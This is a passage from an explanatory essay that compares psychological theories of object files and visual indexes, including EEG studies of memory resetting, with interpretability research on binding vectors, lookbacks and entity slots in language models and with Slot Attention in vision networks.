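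In *What Is an Object File?*, Green and Quilty-Dunn (2021) argue that object files are propositional and use a separate symbol for each feature. They also propose that each file has several memory slots, one for each category of feature. The file for a red square would have "red" in its colour slot and "square" in its shape slot. These slots are divisions inside one file, so the proposal is separate from the dispute over whether working memory has a fixed number of slots for objects.

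If a file stores features separately, people should be able to revise one without changing the others. Balaban and Luria cite experiments in which people updated the colour of just one of the objects they were remembering. This fits the multiple-slots view but is not decisive, because a graphics program can also recolour one shape in a picture. The evidence would be stronger if people lost features independently, for example if they forgot an object's colour but remembered its shape as well as before.

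Some philosophers use object files as evidence for a language of thought, an inner code whose parts combine as words do in a sentence. In "that is red", "that" refers to a thing and "red" describes it, and either part can change while the other stays the same. An object file seems to have this structure. In the Superman example, the part of the file that refers to the object stays the same while "plane" replaces "bird". Defenders of this view accept that the mind also uses other formats, including images. Quilty-Dunn likewise argues in *Perceptual Pluralism* that perception produces representations in more than one format, and counts object files among the discursive, or sentence-like, ones.

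A recent experiment by Caulfield and colleagues offers some support for a sentence-like structure. They showed people a red tilted bar among green tilted bars and asked which English sentence best described the display. People preferred "That red bar is tilted" to "That tilted bar is red". The researchers link this preference to visual memory, which they think is more precise for the feature that did not make the bar stand out, in this case its tilt. But the preference may have another cause. A speaker who wants a listener to find the bar has good reason to say "that red bar", whatever the format of the speaker's own perception.

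The philosopher Ned Block objects that the term "object file" covers two different things. In his view, the files of perception are entirely iconic, while those of thought and working memory are conceptual and partly discursive. Working memory transforms material from perception, sometimes distorting one aspect of an object to make another easier to use. In the preview experiment, people had to retain letters that were no longer on the screen, so the benefit could come from a file in working memory, in which case it would not be evidence about the format of perception.

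Green, in *The Perception–Cognition Border*, replies that format does not separate perception from thought so neatly, since thought can include iconic elements and perception can include non-iconic ones. Current evidence makes it plausible that people store some features separately in memory, but does not establish that they already do so when they first see an object.

### Measuring the number of objects in memory

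Visual working memory is a small store that keeps visual information active for immediate use. Researchers who study it often use "pointer" to mean a link that gives access to one of its contents, and many hold that pointers are content-independent. They look for these pointers in the brain using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp.

Balaban and Luria describe studies by Thyer and colleagues (2022) and Jones and colleagues (2024) that used the pattern of activity across the scalp to identify how many items people were remembering. For a given number of items, the pattern was stable whichever kind of feature people attended to. Storing more features of each object did not affect the pattern in the same way as storing more objects.

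Awh and Vogel (2025) use such results to argue that working memory needs pointers. They treat a pointer as a marker that binds an item to its episodic context, the occasion when the person encountered it. Balaban and Luria agree that pointers do not represent features, but they think this account combines the link to an object with the record of it. A marker that binds an item to an occasion is closer to an object file than to Pylyshyn's index.

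They also point out that the EEG pattern could come from the stored contents instead of the pointers. If each object has one pointer and takes up one unit of memory, the number of pointers equals the number of units, so the signal could reflect either. Like a probe on a neural network, decoding cannot show that the brain uses this signal to find an item.

### When the link to an object breaks

Balaban, Luria and their colleagues tried to separate pointers from contents by breaking the link between them. In their experiments, people watched moving shapes, some of which split into two halves that moved apart. Because a pointer to the whole shape does not match either half, Balaban and Luria predicted that people would be unable to update their memory of the shape and would have to discard it and start again, a process the researchers call resetting.

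In one task, a shape could change while it was moving in full view. People almost always noticed a change in a shape that stayed whole, but had trouble noticing one that happened just as a shape split. By 250 milliseconds after the split, they detected changes almost perfectly again. They still noticed changes to another shape that stayed whole during the split, so the split had not simply distracted them.

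EEG recordings showed a similar interruption. The researchers measured a signal called contralateral delay activity while people remembered objects on one side of the screen. They subtracted activity on the same side of the head from activity on the opposite side:

$$\text{CDA} = V_{\text{opposite}} - V_{\text{same}}$$

This difference grows as a person holds more items in memory and levels off at a point that correlates with that person's capacity. When a shape split, the signal dropped sharply before rising to its level for two objects. If people had simply updated their memory, it should have risen steadily from its level for one object.

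The researchers tested several other explanations for the drop. When the halves had different colours from the start, the signal rose steadily after the split, so the separation alone could not have caused the drop. Surprise was an unlikely cause, since the drop persisted over hundreds of repetitions and occurred when people could predict the split perfectly. The drop also did not occur when objects simply disappeared for about a second and people had to remember them.

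Resetting can also happen without movement. In several experiments, people saw a stationary polygon, followed by a blank screen for 50 milliseconds. The signal dropped if a different polygon then appeared in the same place and people had to remember it instead. It did not drop if the original polygon returned and a second one joined it, even though people had more to remember. Park and colleagues found that a sudden colour change can also cause resetting, which is consistent with the finding that sudden changes of features disrupt the preview benefit.

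The clearest attempt to distinguish pointers from units of memory used coloured shapes that met, moved together, and then separated. The shapes either kept their colours throughout or both turned black when they met. In both versions the signal fell after the shapes met, so people were apparently storing the joined shapes more compactly. When the shapes separated, the signal rose, but for the black shapes it dropped first. Balaban and Luria conclude that each joined pair took up a single unit of memory, but that the black pair had one pointer and the coloured pair had two.

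This is good evidence that the amount a person has stored does not determine whether they can update it. However, the researchers infer the number of pointers from whether a drop occurs. The memory of the coloured shapes may instead have already marked the boundary between them, which would make that memory easier to divide later without a separate layer of pointers.

Lando and colleagues (2025) obtained a related result with three Pac-Man shapes arranged so that people saw an illusory triangle between them. Resetting did not occur when the shapes moved off in different directions and destroyed the triangle. It did occur when half of one shape broke away, even though the triangle was largely intact. Each Pac-Man seems to have had its own pointer, while the triangle had none, despite being a strong visual group.

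### What a pointer follows

Balaban and Luria argue that pointers follow objects rather than particular features or paths. In one experiment, people had to remember only the colours of squares. When a square split, both halves kept its colour, but the signal still dropped. The drop disappeared when the researchers drew a thin frame around each half before the split. The halves moved along the same path with or without the frames, but the frames made them look like two objects from the start.

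The signal also depends on what people expect of physical objects. In animations by Balaban and colleagues (2024), one or two objects crossed a stage and passed behind a screen. Sometimes one object went in and two came out, or two went in and only one came out. The signal dropped in both cases, but not when the researchers added a small black rectangle behind the screen and described it as a hole in the floor, through which objects could climb out or fall. The screen hid the event with or without the hole, so people saw the same thing at the critical moment and differed only in how they could explain it.

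This result is hard to reconcile with Pylyshyn's claim that indexes work without concepts. He could reply that early vision maintains the index while later reasoning decides whether to keep the file, and that the EEG signal reflects only that decision. Balaban and Luria note that the drop shows a broken link's effect on stored memories and does not measure the link directly. But if their pointers are Pylyshyn's indexes, a person's understanding of a scene can affect whether an index stays attached to its object.

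## Binding vectors in language models

Balaban and Luria had to infer people's pointers from a drop in a brain signal. In a language model, researchers can use patching to change a proposed pointer directly and see whether the model's answers change.

*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) examines how language models link people to places in short texts. In one text, Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name Bob's city. A model can learn during training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only this text links Bob to Thailand, so the link must be in the activations that the model computes from the text. Researchers call Alice and Bob the entities, and the two countries their attributes.

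### Matching marks

Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model marks an entity and its attribute as belonging together by adding a vector to each. They call the mark a binding ID. If $k$ is the number of the pair, counting from 0, the activations for entity $e$ and attribute $a$ are

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f_E(e)$ and $f_A(a)$ represent the entity and the attribute, while $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the binding vectors for pair $k$. The activation for "Bob" is $f_E(\text{Bob}) + b_E(1)$, and the one for "Thailand" is $f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(1)$. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the attribute whose binding vector matches Bob's, which is Thailand, and gives its capital. The binding vectors are content-independent, so they would be the same if the second sentence were about Carol and Peru.

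This account makes two predictions, which Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability and position independence. Factorizability means that an entity's or attribute's own activation contains everything the model uses about it. Suppose the researchers run the model on another text, in which the first person lives in the capital of Italy, and copy the activation for "Italy" over the one for "France". The copied vector carries the mark of a first pair, so the model should now place Alice in Rome and still place Bob in Bangkok. When the researchers tested this on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, the answers changed as predicted. When they replaced both members of a pair, the model answered correctly about the new person and gave the cities nearly equal probabilities when asked about the old one.

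Position independence means that the model can match the marks wherever the marked vectors are in the text. LLaMA models account for the distance between tokens inside each attention layer and do not store positions in the residual stream, so researchers can change a vector's apparent position without altering its contents. Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the positions of the two people's vectors, and the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries' vectors slightly raised the probability of whichever country now came later, regardless of which person the question was about. This looks like a general bias towards recent text, since a change in who lives where would have affected the two questions in opposite ways.

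### Exchanging the marks

The formulas also suggest a way to move a mark on its own. Feng and Steinhardt could not measure a single binding vector, because a model always produces it together with an entity or an attribute. They could measure the difference between two of them:

$$\Delta_E(1) = \Gamma_E(e,1) - \Gamma_E(e,0) = b_E(1) - b_E(0)$$

They estimated this difference by averaging over 500 samples, so that the particular names cancelled out. Adding $\Delta_E(1)$ to Alice's activation and subtracting it from Bob's should exchange their marks, and a similar difference, $\Delta_A(1)$, should do the same for the countries. The researchers then scored the model's answers against the original text:

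| Marks exchanged | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Accuracy fell to near zero because the model consistently placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. If the change had merely damaged the activations, the model would have chosen between the two cities at random, with an accuracy of about 0.5. Exchanging both sets of marks made them match again and restored the original answers. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or above, so the effect depends on the particular directions.

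Exchanging the marks also affected further reasoning. In a harder task, the question stated which colour the resident of each of four cities liked. A larger LLaMA model had to use the country whose capital Elizabeth lived in to work out her city, and then the colour she liked. Exchanging one set of marks cut accuracy from about 0.75 to about 0.25, and exchanging both sets almost completely restored it.

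If binding vectors don't depend on content, those from one kind of text should work in another. Feng and Steinhardt removed the binding vectors from a model's representations of texts about three people and three countries, then added vectors estimated from other tasks. Chance accuracy was 0.33, and vectors from the same task gave 0.88. Vectors from texts that listed all the people before all the countries gave 0.87, those from texts about favourite foods gave 0.80, and those from texts about coloured shapes gave 0.71. Vectors from short biographies gave only 0.47, perhaps because each attribute in that task was about a sentence long instead of a single token. They found binding vectors in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, LLaMA and Pythia, and exchanging the vectors worked better in larger models.

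They also tested whether a model can use marks it did not produce. They erased the difference between the marks of two pairs and added new vectors, made by combining the estimated differences in various proportions. Accuracy was close to 50% when the two pairs received similar vectors, as if the model could not tell the pairs apart. It was high when the vectors were far enough apart, even for combinations well outside the range of the original marks. Binding vectors therefore seem to be points in a continuous space, and two pairs stay distinct only if their points are not too close together.

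### Order of mention

Feng and Steinhardt numbered the pairs in the order they appeared but did not establish what distinguishes one mark from the next. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that it is largely order. They prompted Llama 2 with texts that listed seven objects in seven boxes, beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. The model then had to continue "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations for the box's letter in this phrase and looked for the directions along which the activations varied most. In the middle layers, the boxes' activations lay along one of these directions in the order the text had mentioned the boxes.

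The researchers then shifted the activation for "Z" along this direction in equal steps. After one step the model answered "stone", and after two it answered "map". Further steps produced objects later in the list, although the model sometimes repeated an object or skipped one. According to Dai and colleagues, each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step of fixed size may stay within one range or jump over the next.

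Dai and colleagues tested whether the direction encodes how many boxes precede a given box or how many tokens do. They put filler phrases of different lengths at the start of the text, which moved every box to a later token but kept the boxes in the same order. The values along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with filler length.

Marks that depend on order are compatible with position independence because the two findings concern different stages. The order of the pairs seems to determine which mark each one receives as the model processes the text. Feng and Steinhardt moved the vectors after the model had formed them, so Bob's vector still carried the mark of the second pair when it appeared to come first. Similarly, a cloakroom may number its tickets in order of arrival, but a coat with tag 2 still belongs to the holder of ticket 2 if an attendant moves it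 to another hook.

Dai and colleagues also rewrote the texts so that they no longer said which object was in which box. For example, an apple and Box E were now in different places. The order values of the objects and boxes corresponded almost as closely as before. The model apparently numbers things whether or not the text relates them, so matching numbers alone do not show that it represents two things as belonging together. The researchers analysed only the activations in the final phrase, so their results also do not show how the model first assigns the numbers.

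A single number is not enough if a text gives several facts about each entity. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), Dai, Heinzerling and Inui describe a subspace with directions for the entity's number and the relation's number, like the rows and columns of a table. When they changed the content of the text but kept both numbers the same, the layout stayed similar.

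The model may also number facts rather than entities. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, examined the activation at the end of a question and found that it is roughly the sum of two vectors:

$$h(C,q) \approx c_C + a_p$$

The vector $c_C$ depends on the text $C$, and $a_p$ depends only on whether the question $q$ is about the first fact, the second, and so on. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. In each of three models, the activation for questions about someone like Carol was closer to the usual one for a second fact in at least 96% of cases.

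Zhou also measured how the activation changed between questions about different facts and averaged the change over many texts. Zhou then added this average to the activation for a question about a new text, which contained four facts with different names and foods. For example, adding the average change from the first fact to the second should make the model answer with the new text's second food. The averages produced the intended answer 84% of the time in a Qwen model, 54% in a Gemma model and 36% in a Llama model, while random directions almost never did. The numbering is therefore common to many texts, but how well it transfers depends heavily on the model.

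This numbering seems to develop early in training. Zhou examined saved versions of OLMo 2 and found that after 5 billion tokens of training, the model's activations for questions were organised as if by the person's name. By 42 billion tokens, they were organised by order of mention, although the model still answered only about half the questions correctly.

### Looking back for the answer

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model gets from a question to a word in the text, which matching marks do not explain. The paper uses stories about two people in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds.

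The researchers describe a process they call a lookback, in which the model copies a piece of reference information, such as "first person", to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside information that may be useful later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later token. An attention head computes a query from the pointer and a key from the address, and when they match, it brings the payload to the later token. This suits a model that processes a story before the question, because it can store information under an address without predicting which part the question will require.

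To answer what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model performs two lookbacks:

1. In the binding lookback, the address is at the word "beer" and consists of the order numbers for Bob and the bottle. The question supplies matching pointers. The payload is the drink's own number, "first drink".
2. In the answer lookback, "first drink" becomes the pointer, and the payload is the word "beer".

The model therefore retrieves a number before it retrieves a word. Prakash and colleagues tested this in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using one story in which the correct answer was coffee, the second drink, and another with different drinks in which it was tea, the first drink. They copied the activation of the last token from the tea story into the coffee story, one layer at a time. When they copied it at a layer after 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it at a layer from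 34 to 52, it answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story.

Beer was the first drink in the coffee story but not the correct answer to either question, so the copied activation must have carried something like "first drink" rather than the name of a drink. This is particularly good evidence for a content-independent pointer, because neither a copied answer nor general damage would consistently produce "beer".

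Prakash and colleagues also swapped the order information at the people and containers in a story. The answer stayed the same, because the address and the pointer both come from that information and changed together. When they held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer changed, the model gave the other drink. Feng and Steinhardt saw a similar pattern when they swapped marks, since changing one side reversed the answers and changing both restored them.

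### Three ways to retrieve an entity

Feng and Steinhardt, like Prakash and colleagues, mostly used texts with two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models lists of up to 20 groups and found that order becomes less reliable for finding the answer as the list grows. They distinguish three mechanisms, all of which can contribute to the same answer. The positional mechanism retrieves whatever is at the right place in the list, and the lexical mechanism uses the word in the question to find the word that goes with it. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that originated at the answer word and leads back to it.

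In normal use, all three mechanisms lead to the same word, so the researchers had to design texts that would separate them. In their example, the original text states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. The question is what Tim loves, and the answer is tea. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea. This time the question is what Ann loves, and the answer is pie. The researchers copied the last token's activation from the second run into the first, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer:

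| Mechanism | What the copied activation carries | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | Jam |
| Lexical | The name "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |

If copying the activation has no effect, the answer remains tea.

The reflexive mechanism is needed because attention in these models can only draw on earlier tokens. Suppose the question is who loves tea. "Tim" comes before "tea" in the sentence, so the model cannot store "tea" at the token for "Tim" and use it to find him. It can copy a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea", and from there to the question. The models relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group, and mainly on the lexical one when it came last.

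A copied answer would also have produced "pie", so the researchers ruled this out by changing the second text so that its answer was "cod", which did not appear in the original. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the activation from the same layer as before, but it did when they copied it from the next layer. The earlier activation therefore seems to contain a pointer that fails if its target is missing, and the later one contains the answer itself.

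In a list of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined nearly all answers when the copied activation pointed to the first or last group, but only about 20% when it pointed to the middle of the list. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the indicated one, which suggests that the model represented position only roughly. Padding shorter lists to the length of the longest made little difference, so the main cause of the drop is the number of groups, not the amount of text. Zhou found that the vectors for later facts lie closer together and are harder to reach, which may explain the drop. This also fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that models confuse nearby binding vectors.

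Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of each group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ respectively. The positional term is a bell curve around $i_P$, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring groups, and the curve is wider when $i_P$ is in the middle of the list. Each of the other two terms raises the score of a single group. The weights $w$ and the width $\sigma$ come from fitting the formula to the model's responses.

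On new combinations of the three indices, the formula's probabilities scored 95% for similarity to those of a small Gemma model, while a version that used only the exact position scored 44%. These scores are not the share of answers predicted correctly. The position-only version did worse than assigning every group the same probability, which scored 50%. Position still matters, because leaving it out of the combined formula reduced the score to about 67%.

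The balance between the mechanisms also depends on a model's architecture. Enouen and Galhotra (2026) compared 22 models in *Shifting Mechanisms*. Thirteen use the same type of position encoding, RoPE, in every layer, and in all thirteen the positional mechanism had the largest share of the three. The other nine, which include the newer Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, treat position differently in different layers, and none of them relied most on the positional mechanism. Its share ranged from 65% in one Qwen model to 22% in one Gemma 4 model.

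These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that differed only in their attention and position encoding. In two of the small models, some layers could attend only to nearby tokens. This restriction alone did not reduce the role of position. When the layers that could attend to the whole text also had no position encoding, the ratio of positional to other retrieval fell from 0.30 to 0.14.

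This complicates Zhou's conclusion that models address facts by order rather than by name. Zhou mostly used lists of four facts, where position works well. Order explained 66% of the relevant variation in the Qwen model but only 29% in Gemma 3. The transfer of order information was weakest in Llama, which uses RoPE throughout, so architecture is not the whole explanation. Models may also store order and names separately. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reports separate subspaces for them in the queries and keys of attention heads.

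### Comparison with visual indexes

A binding vector resembles a visual index in that it is the same whatever entity it marks, and the model uses it to retrieve that entity's attributes. The causal evidence is more direct than any available for people, since nobody can swap the indexes on two of a person's targets and ask what colour each one is. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also describes the ordering information in language models as content-independent. Vision-language models seem to use a spatial counterpart, the position ID, to find objects in an image.

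Even if a binding vector is independent of an entity's features, it seems to encode the order in which the entity was mentioned, whereas Pylyshyn's index encodes nothing about its object. In this respect, binding vectors are closer to Treisman's theory, with order of mention taking the place of location.

Another difference is that a model assigns each mark according to a place in a sequence, whereas an object captures a visual index. If Zhou is right, two people can share a mark because the text mentions them in the same fact. The experiments also do not include a close equivalent of tracking identical crosses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave every entity in a list a different name, so their models never had to distinguish two individuals with the same description. An order number could in principle distinguish them, but these results do not show that it does.

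A binding vector is more like the letters on a textbook diagram than a finger resting on an object, because it works only if the same mark appears in more than one place. The vector has to be on both the entity and the attribute, and Feng and Steinhardt found that the token after the entity carries it too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar spread in the question. When they stopped the last token from attending to the word the question was about, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%, and when they also blocked the token after that word, it fell to 8%. The lookback pointer is closer to Pylyshyn's finger, since it gives access to one particular place, but the model creates it only when a question arrives.

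Models can also answer without a content-independent mark. Feng and Steinhardt found an exception in a multiple-choice task, where a model had to learn which letter stood for "Positive" and which for "Negative". They used two texts that assigned the letters in opposite ways. Copying only the activations for the end of each word and the space after it from one text to the other switched the model's choice of letter, although those tokens were identical in both texts. The model had apparently stored the letter directly with the word, since copying would have changed nothing if the activations had carried only the word's meaning and an order mark.

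The lexical mechanism, another such route, resembles finding a thing by its description, which Pylyshyn rejected for vision because an object's properties can change. Names in a short text rarely change or apply to two people, so a language model can often use them to identify people. A correct answer about Tim is therefore weak evidence that the model used anything like an index, because it could have found "tea" through his name.

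## Entity slots and object slots in networks

Binding vectors mark which entity and attribute belong together, but a network also has to hold information about each thing somewhere in its activations. Researchers use the word "slot" for two places where a network can hold this information. An entity slot is a set of directions in a token's activation that holds information about one entity according to its role in the text. Researchers found entity slots in trained language models that nobody had designed to contain them. An object slot is a vector that engineers build into a network, usually one for vision, so that training will fill it with the features of one object. Green and Quilty-Dunn propose a third kind of slot, which holds one category of feature inside a single object file.

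### Two characters at one token

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, asked whether a single token can carry information about several entities at once. They prepared 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters for a story. Each description is four sentences long and implies one of 15 traits, such as "patient" or "brave". George, for instance, likes to watch raindrops run slowly down a window, which suggests he is calm. The researchers gave the prompts to Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers, and recorded its residual stream in layer 45 at the full stop of each sentence.

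An ordinary probe gives one answer for each activation, so it could not read both George's trait and the next character's from the same full stop. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore built a multi-slot probe, which contains several classifiers and learns which of them to use for each character:

$$\alpha_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}(R_e^\top h_t), \qquad p_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, W_k^\top h_t\Big)$$

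Here $h_t$ is the activation at full stop $t$. The weights $W_k$ of classifier $k$ turn $h_t$ into a score for every trait. Character $e$'s router $R_e$ sets how much each classifier counts, and $p_{e,t}$ is the resulting probability of each trait for that character. All eight characters share the same classifiers, and the researchers did not specify what any classifier should specialise in.

With four classifiers, one came to specialise in the character the text was currently describing, and another in the character described just before. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. If Mark's description follows George's, the probe reads Mark's trait through the current-entity slot and George's through the prior-entity slot. Once the text moves on to a third character, the probe reads Mark's trait through the prior-entity slot.

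The probe identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's well. It did much worse on characters before that, except for the first one in the list, whose trait remained readable deep into the passage. Overall accuracy rose from 29.7% with one classifier to 47.0% with two, and then more slowly to 56.3% with four. The first increase is about as large as expected. A description can be paired with a character the text has introduced by then in 36 ways, and that character is the current one in 8 of them and the previous one in 7. A probe that could read only the current character's trait would get 22% right, plus some lucky guesses, and also reading the previous character's would raise that to about 42%.

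The slots for the current and previous characters use different directions for the same trait, such as "calm". Their classifiers' weights were nearly uncorrelated (r = .11). The pattern of similarities among the 15 traits also matched only weakly between the slots (r = .34), so the model does not simply rotate one set of trait vectors to obtain the other. Using two classifiers instead of one raised accuracy similarly in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 0.6 billion.

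Bogdan and Lindsey found the same two slots when the user and the model took turns describing characters. No slot was reserved for either speaker. A further slot held characters the current speaker had described earlier, so its contents depended on whose turn it was.

### What the model uses each slot for

Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether the model uses this information by giving it short lists. In one, Zed is strong, Alice is tall, Bob is cool, Carol is funny, David is brave and Elaine is organised. The model had to name the person listed after Alice, in this case Bob. In a second version, Alice and Carol swap places, so the answer is David.

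The researchers copied the activations for Bob's and David's sentences from the second version into the first and left Alice's sentence alone. Bob's tokens now carried "the previous character is Carol", and David's carried "the previous character is Alice". The model's answer shifted towards David. Copying only the keys had a larger effect than copying only the values, which suggests that attention heads find the answer by attending to a token whose previous character is Alice.

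The model also uses the prior-entity slot to judge whether neighbouring characters have opposite traits. To test this, the researchers changed the activation at the word "cool" in Bob's sentence, subtracting the direction for a tall previous character and adding the one for an uncool previous character. This made the model more likely to report a conflict, and the reverse change made it less likely to do so. Copying an activation would not have isolated the slot, because the copied activation could already contain the model's judgment that two traits conflict.

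The intervention worked only when it changed the input to each layer's feed-forward network, the part that processes each token separately. Changing the keys and values that later tokens read did not work. The model therefore seems to compare the two characters at Bob's token, before it reaches the question.

Questions about a single character gave a different result. When the model had to report whether anyone in the list was tall, copying in the tokens of a tall Alice pushed it towards "yes". The next character's tokens also carried Alice's height, but copying them in had almost no effect. The same happened when the model had to name the tall character. Bogdan and Lindsey compare this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they report not seeing, though they warn against over-anthropomorphising.

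The comparison may be too strong. In these tests, Alice's own tokens still held the original information, so the model had a more direct source than the copy at Bob's tokens. The experiments show that the model does not use the copy when the original is available, but it might use the copy if the original were missing.

### Two facts at one word

Bogdan and Lindsey also wrote sentences in which one word completes two facts, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food". The next sentence reverses the roles, so Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks. A language model reads from left to right, so it cannot connect Alice with food until it reaches the word "food", where it also has to connect Bob with food. The model then has to complete a statement such as "Bob is the one who prepares" with "drinks".

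The test used 100 pairs of sentences like this, each with four endings. Guessing would score 50%, and a model could reach 75% by storing one of the two facts at each object and guessing the other. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-235B, also made frequent mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest closed models in the test, succeeded most consistently.

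Most models were almost perfect when four separate sentences stated the four facts. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which lets a model store one fact at each name. The difficulty therefore probably comes from having to store two facts at one word rather than from the number of facts. The original wording is also less common than either alternative, so unfamiliar grammar could explain part of the gap.

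How the successful models do this is unknown. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that a model could combine each subject and verb into a single vector, such as one for "Alice prepares", or keep each pair in its own slot at the word "food". It could also avoid the problem by storing one of the facts at the next token. A model that reasons in writing can avoid the problem more easily by first rewriting the sentence as two. The researchers did not allow this in their tests, so the failures may matter less in ordinary use.

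### Roles and individuals

An entity slot is tied to a role in the text. While the text describes Alice, her trait is in the current-entity slot. When the text moves on to Bob, her trait is in the prior-entity slot, and by the time it describes Carol, Alice's trait is much harder to read out. The slots work like the words "today" and "yesterday", which refer to different days as time passes.

An object file stays with its object even when its contents change, as in the Superman example, whereas an entity slot keeps the same role while the entity in it changes. The model also leaves the original information in place when it copies a trait to later tokens, so it has several partial records of Alice and no single file to update.

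It is also unclear how well an entity slot collects features. Each character in the main experiment had only one trait for the probe to find, so the results do not show whether a slot would keep two traits of the same character together. The prior-entity slot carries both a name and a trait, but the model did not use it to answer questions about which name went with which trait.

### Slot Attention

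Engineers build object slots by giving a network a small set of vectors and training it so that each vector represents one object. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) contrast this approach, which enforces binding by design, with binding that an ordinary vision transformer might learn without an added module.

Most recent networks with object slots build on a method called Slot Attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced for still images. They describe its slots as akin to object files because all the slots share one format and any slot can hold any object. In an earlier design called capsule networks, each unit could specialise in one type of object. Slot Attention works as follows:

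1. An image-processing network turns the picture into a grid of vectors, each of which includes information about its position.
2. The slots start as random vectors, all drawn from the same distribution.
3. Each slot produces a query, and each grid position produces a key and a value. The match between position $i$ and slot $j$ is a score, $M_{ij}$, which the network converts into a weight, $a_{ij}$.
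4. Each slot receives an average, $u_j$, of the values at all positions, in proportion to its weights.
5. A small recurrent network, the same one for every slot, combines this average with what the slot already held.

The network repeats steps 3 to 5, usually three times. The weights and averages are

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(M_{ij})}{\sum_{l} \exp(M_{il})}, \qquad u_j = \frac{\sum_i a_{ij} v_i}{\sum_i a_{ij}}$$

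In Slot Attention's first formula, each position's weights sum to 1 across the slots, so one slot can gain weight on a patch only if other slots lose some. For example, if a patch scores 2 with one slot and 0 with the only other slot, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. In ordinary transformer attention, each query's weights sum to 1 across positions, so two queries can both put nearly all their weight on the same patch.

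Researchers describe this as competition between slots. Suppose one slot starts with a slightly better match to the corner of a red square. It takes in more of the corner's features, so its next query matches the rest of the square better, and its share of the square grows. Locatello and colleagues found that the slots still mixed parts of several objects after one round but were already specialising in single objects by the second. When the researchers made the weights sum to 1 across positions instead, performance fell significantly.

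The network learns this without object labels. A decoder turns each slot into a partial picture and a mask that shows where the picture applies, then combines the masked pictures to reproduce the image. Training reduces the difference between this reconstruction and the original.

Researchers score the result with the adjusted Rand index, which compares the network's grouping of pixels with the true grouping. A random grouping scores about 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. Slot Attention scored 98.8% on computer-generated scenes of up to six simple solids. A version without most of the learned parts, essentially a standard clustering algorithm, scored 75.5%.

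The method has no built-in concept of an object. Locatello and colleagues point out that it could equally well group an image by colour or by region, and that only the training task leads it to group by object. On one dataset, one of their five training runs divided the images into stripes.

Identical objects are hard to separate because their colours and shapes match any query equally well. Slot Attention can separate them because the grid vectors also contain positions and the slots start from different random values. Two slots that started the same would produce the same query, receive the same average and stay the same through every round. In one example, the network described two identical, partly overlapping objects separately. When the researchers removed the position information, the network grouped pixels much less accurately. The method therefore depends on location to keep an object's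 features together, as Treisman's theory does.

An object slot is less like Pylyshyn's index, because the network finds an object's patches using a query computed from what the slot already stores about that object.

Designers also have to choose the number of slots. Locatello and colleagues used seven for scenes of up to six objects, and spare slots held only background. Because all slots start from the same distribution, the researchers could add more after training. A network trained on scenes of up to six objects still grouped pixels well in scenes of up to ten when they gave it 11 slots. They suggest using a rough upper limit on the number of objects likely to be in a scene.

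### A network built from object files

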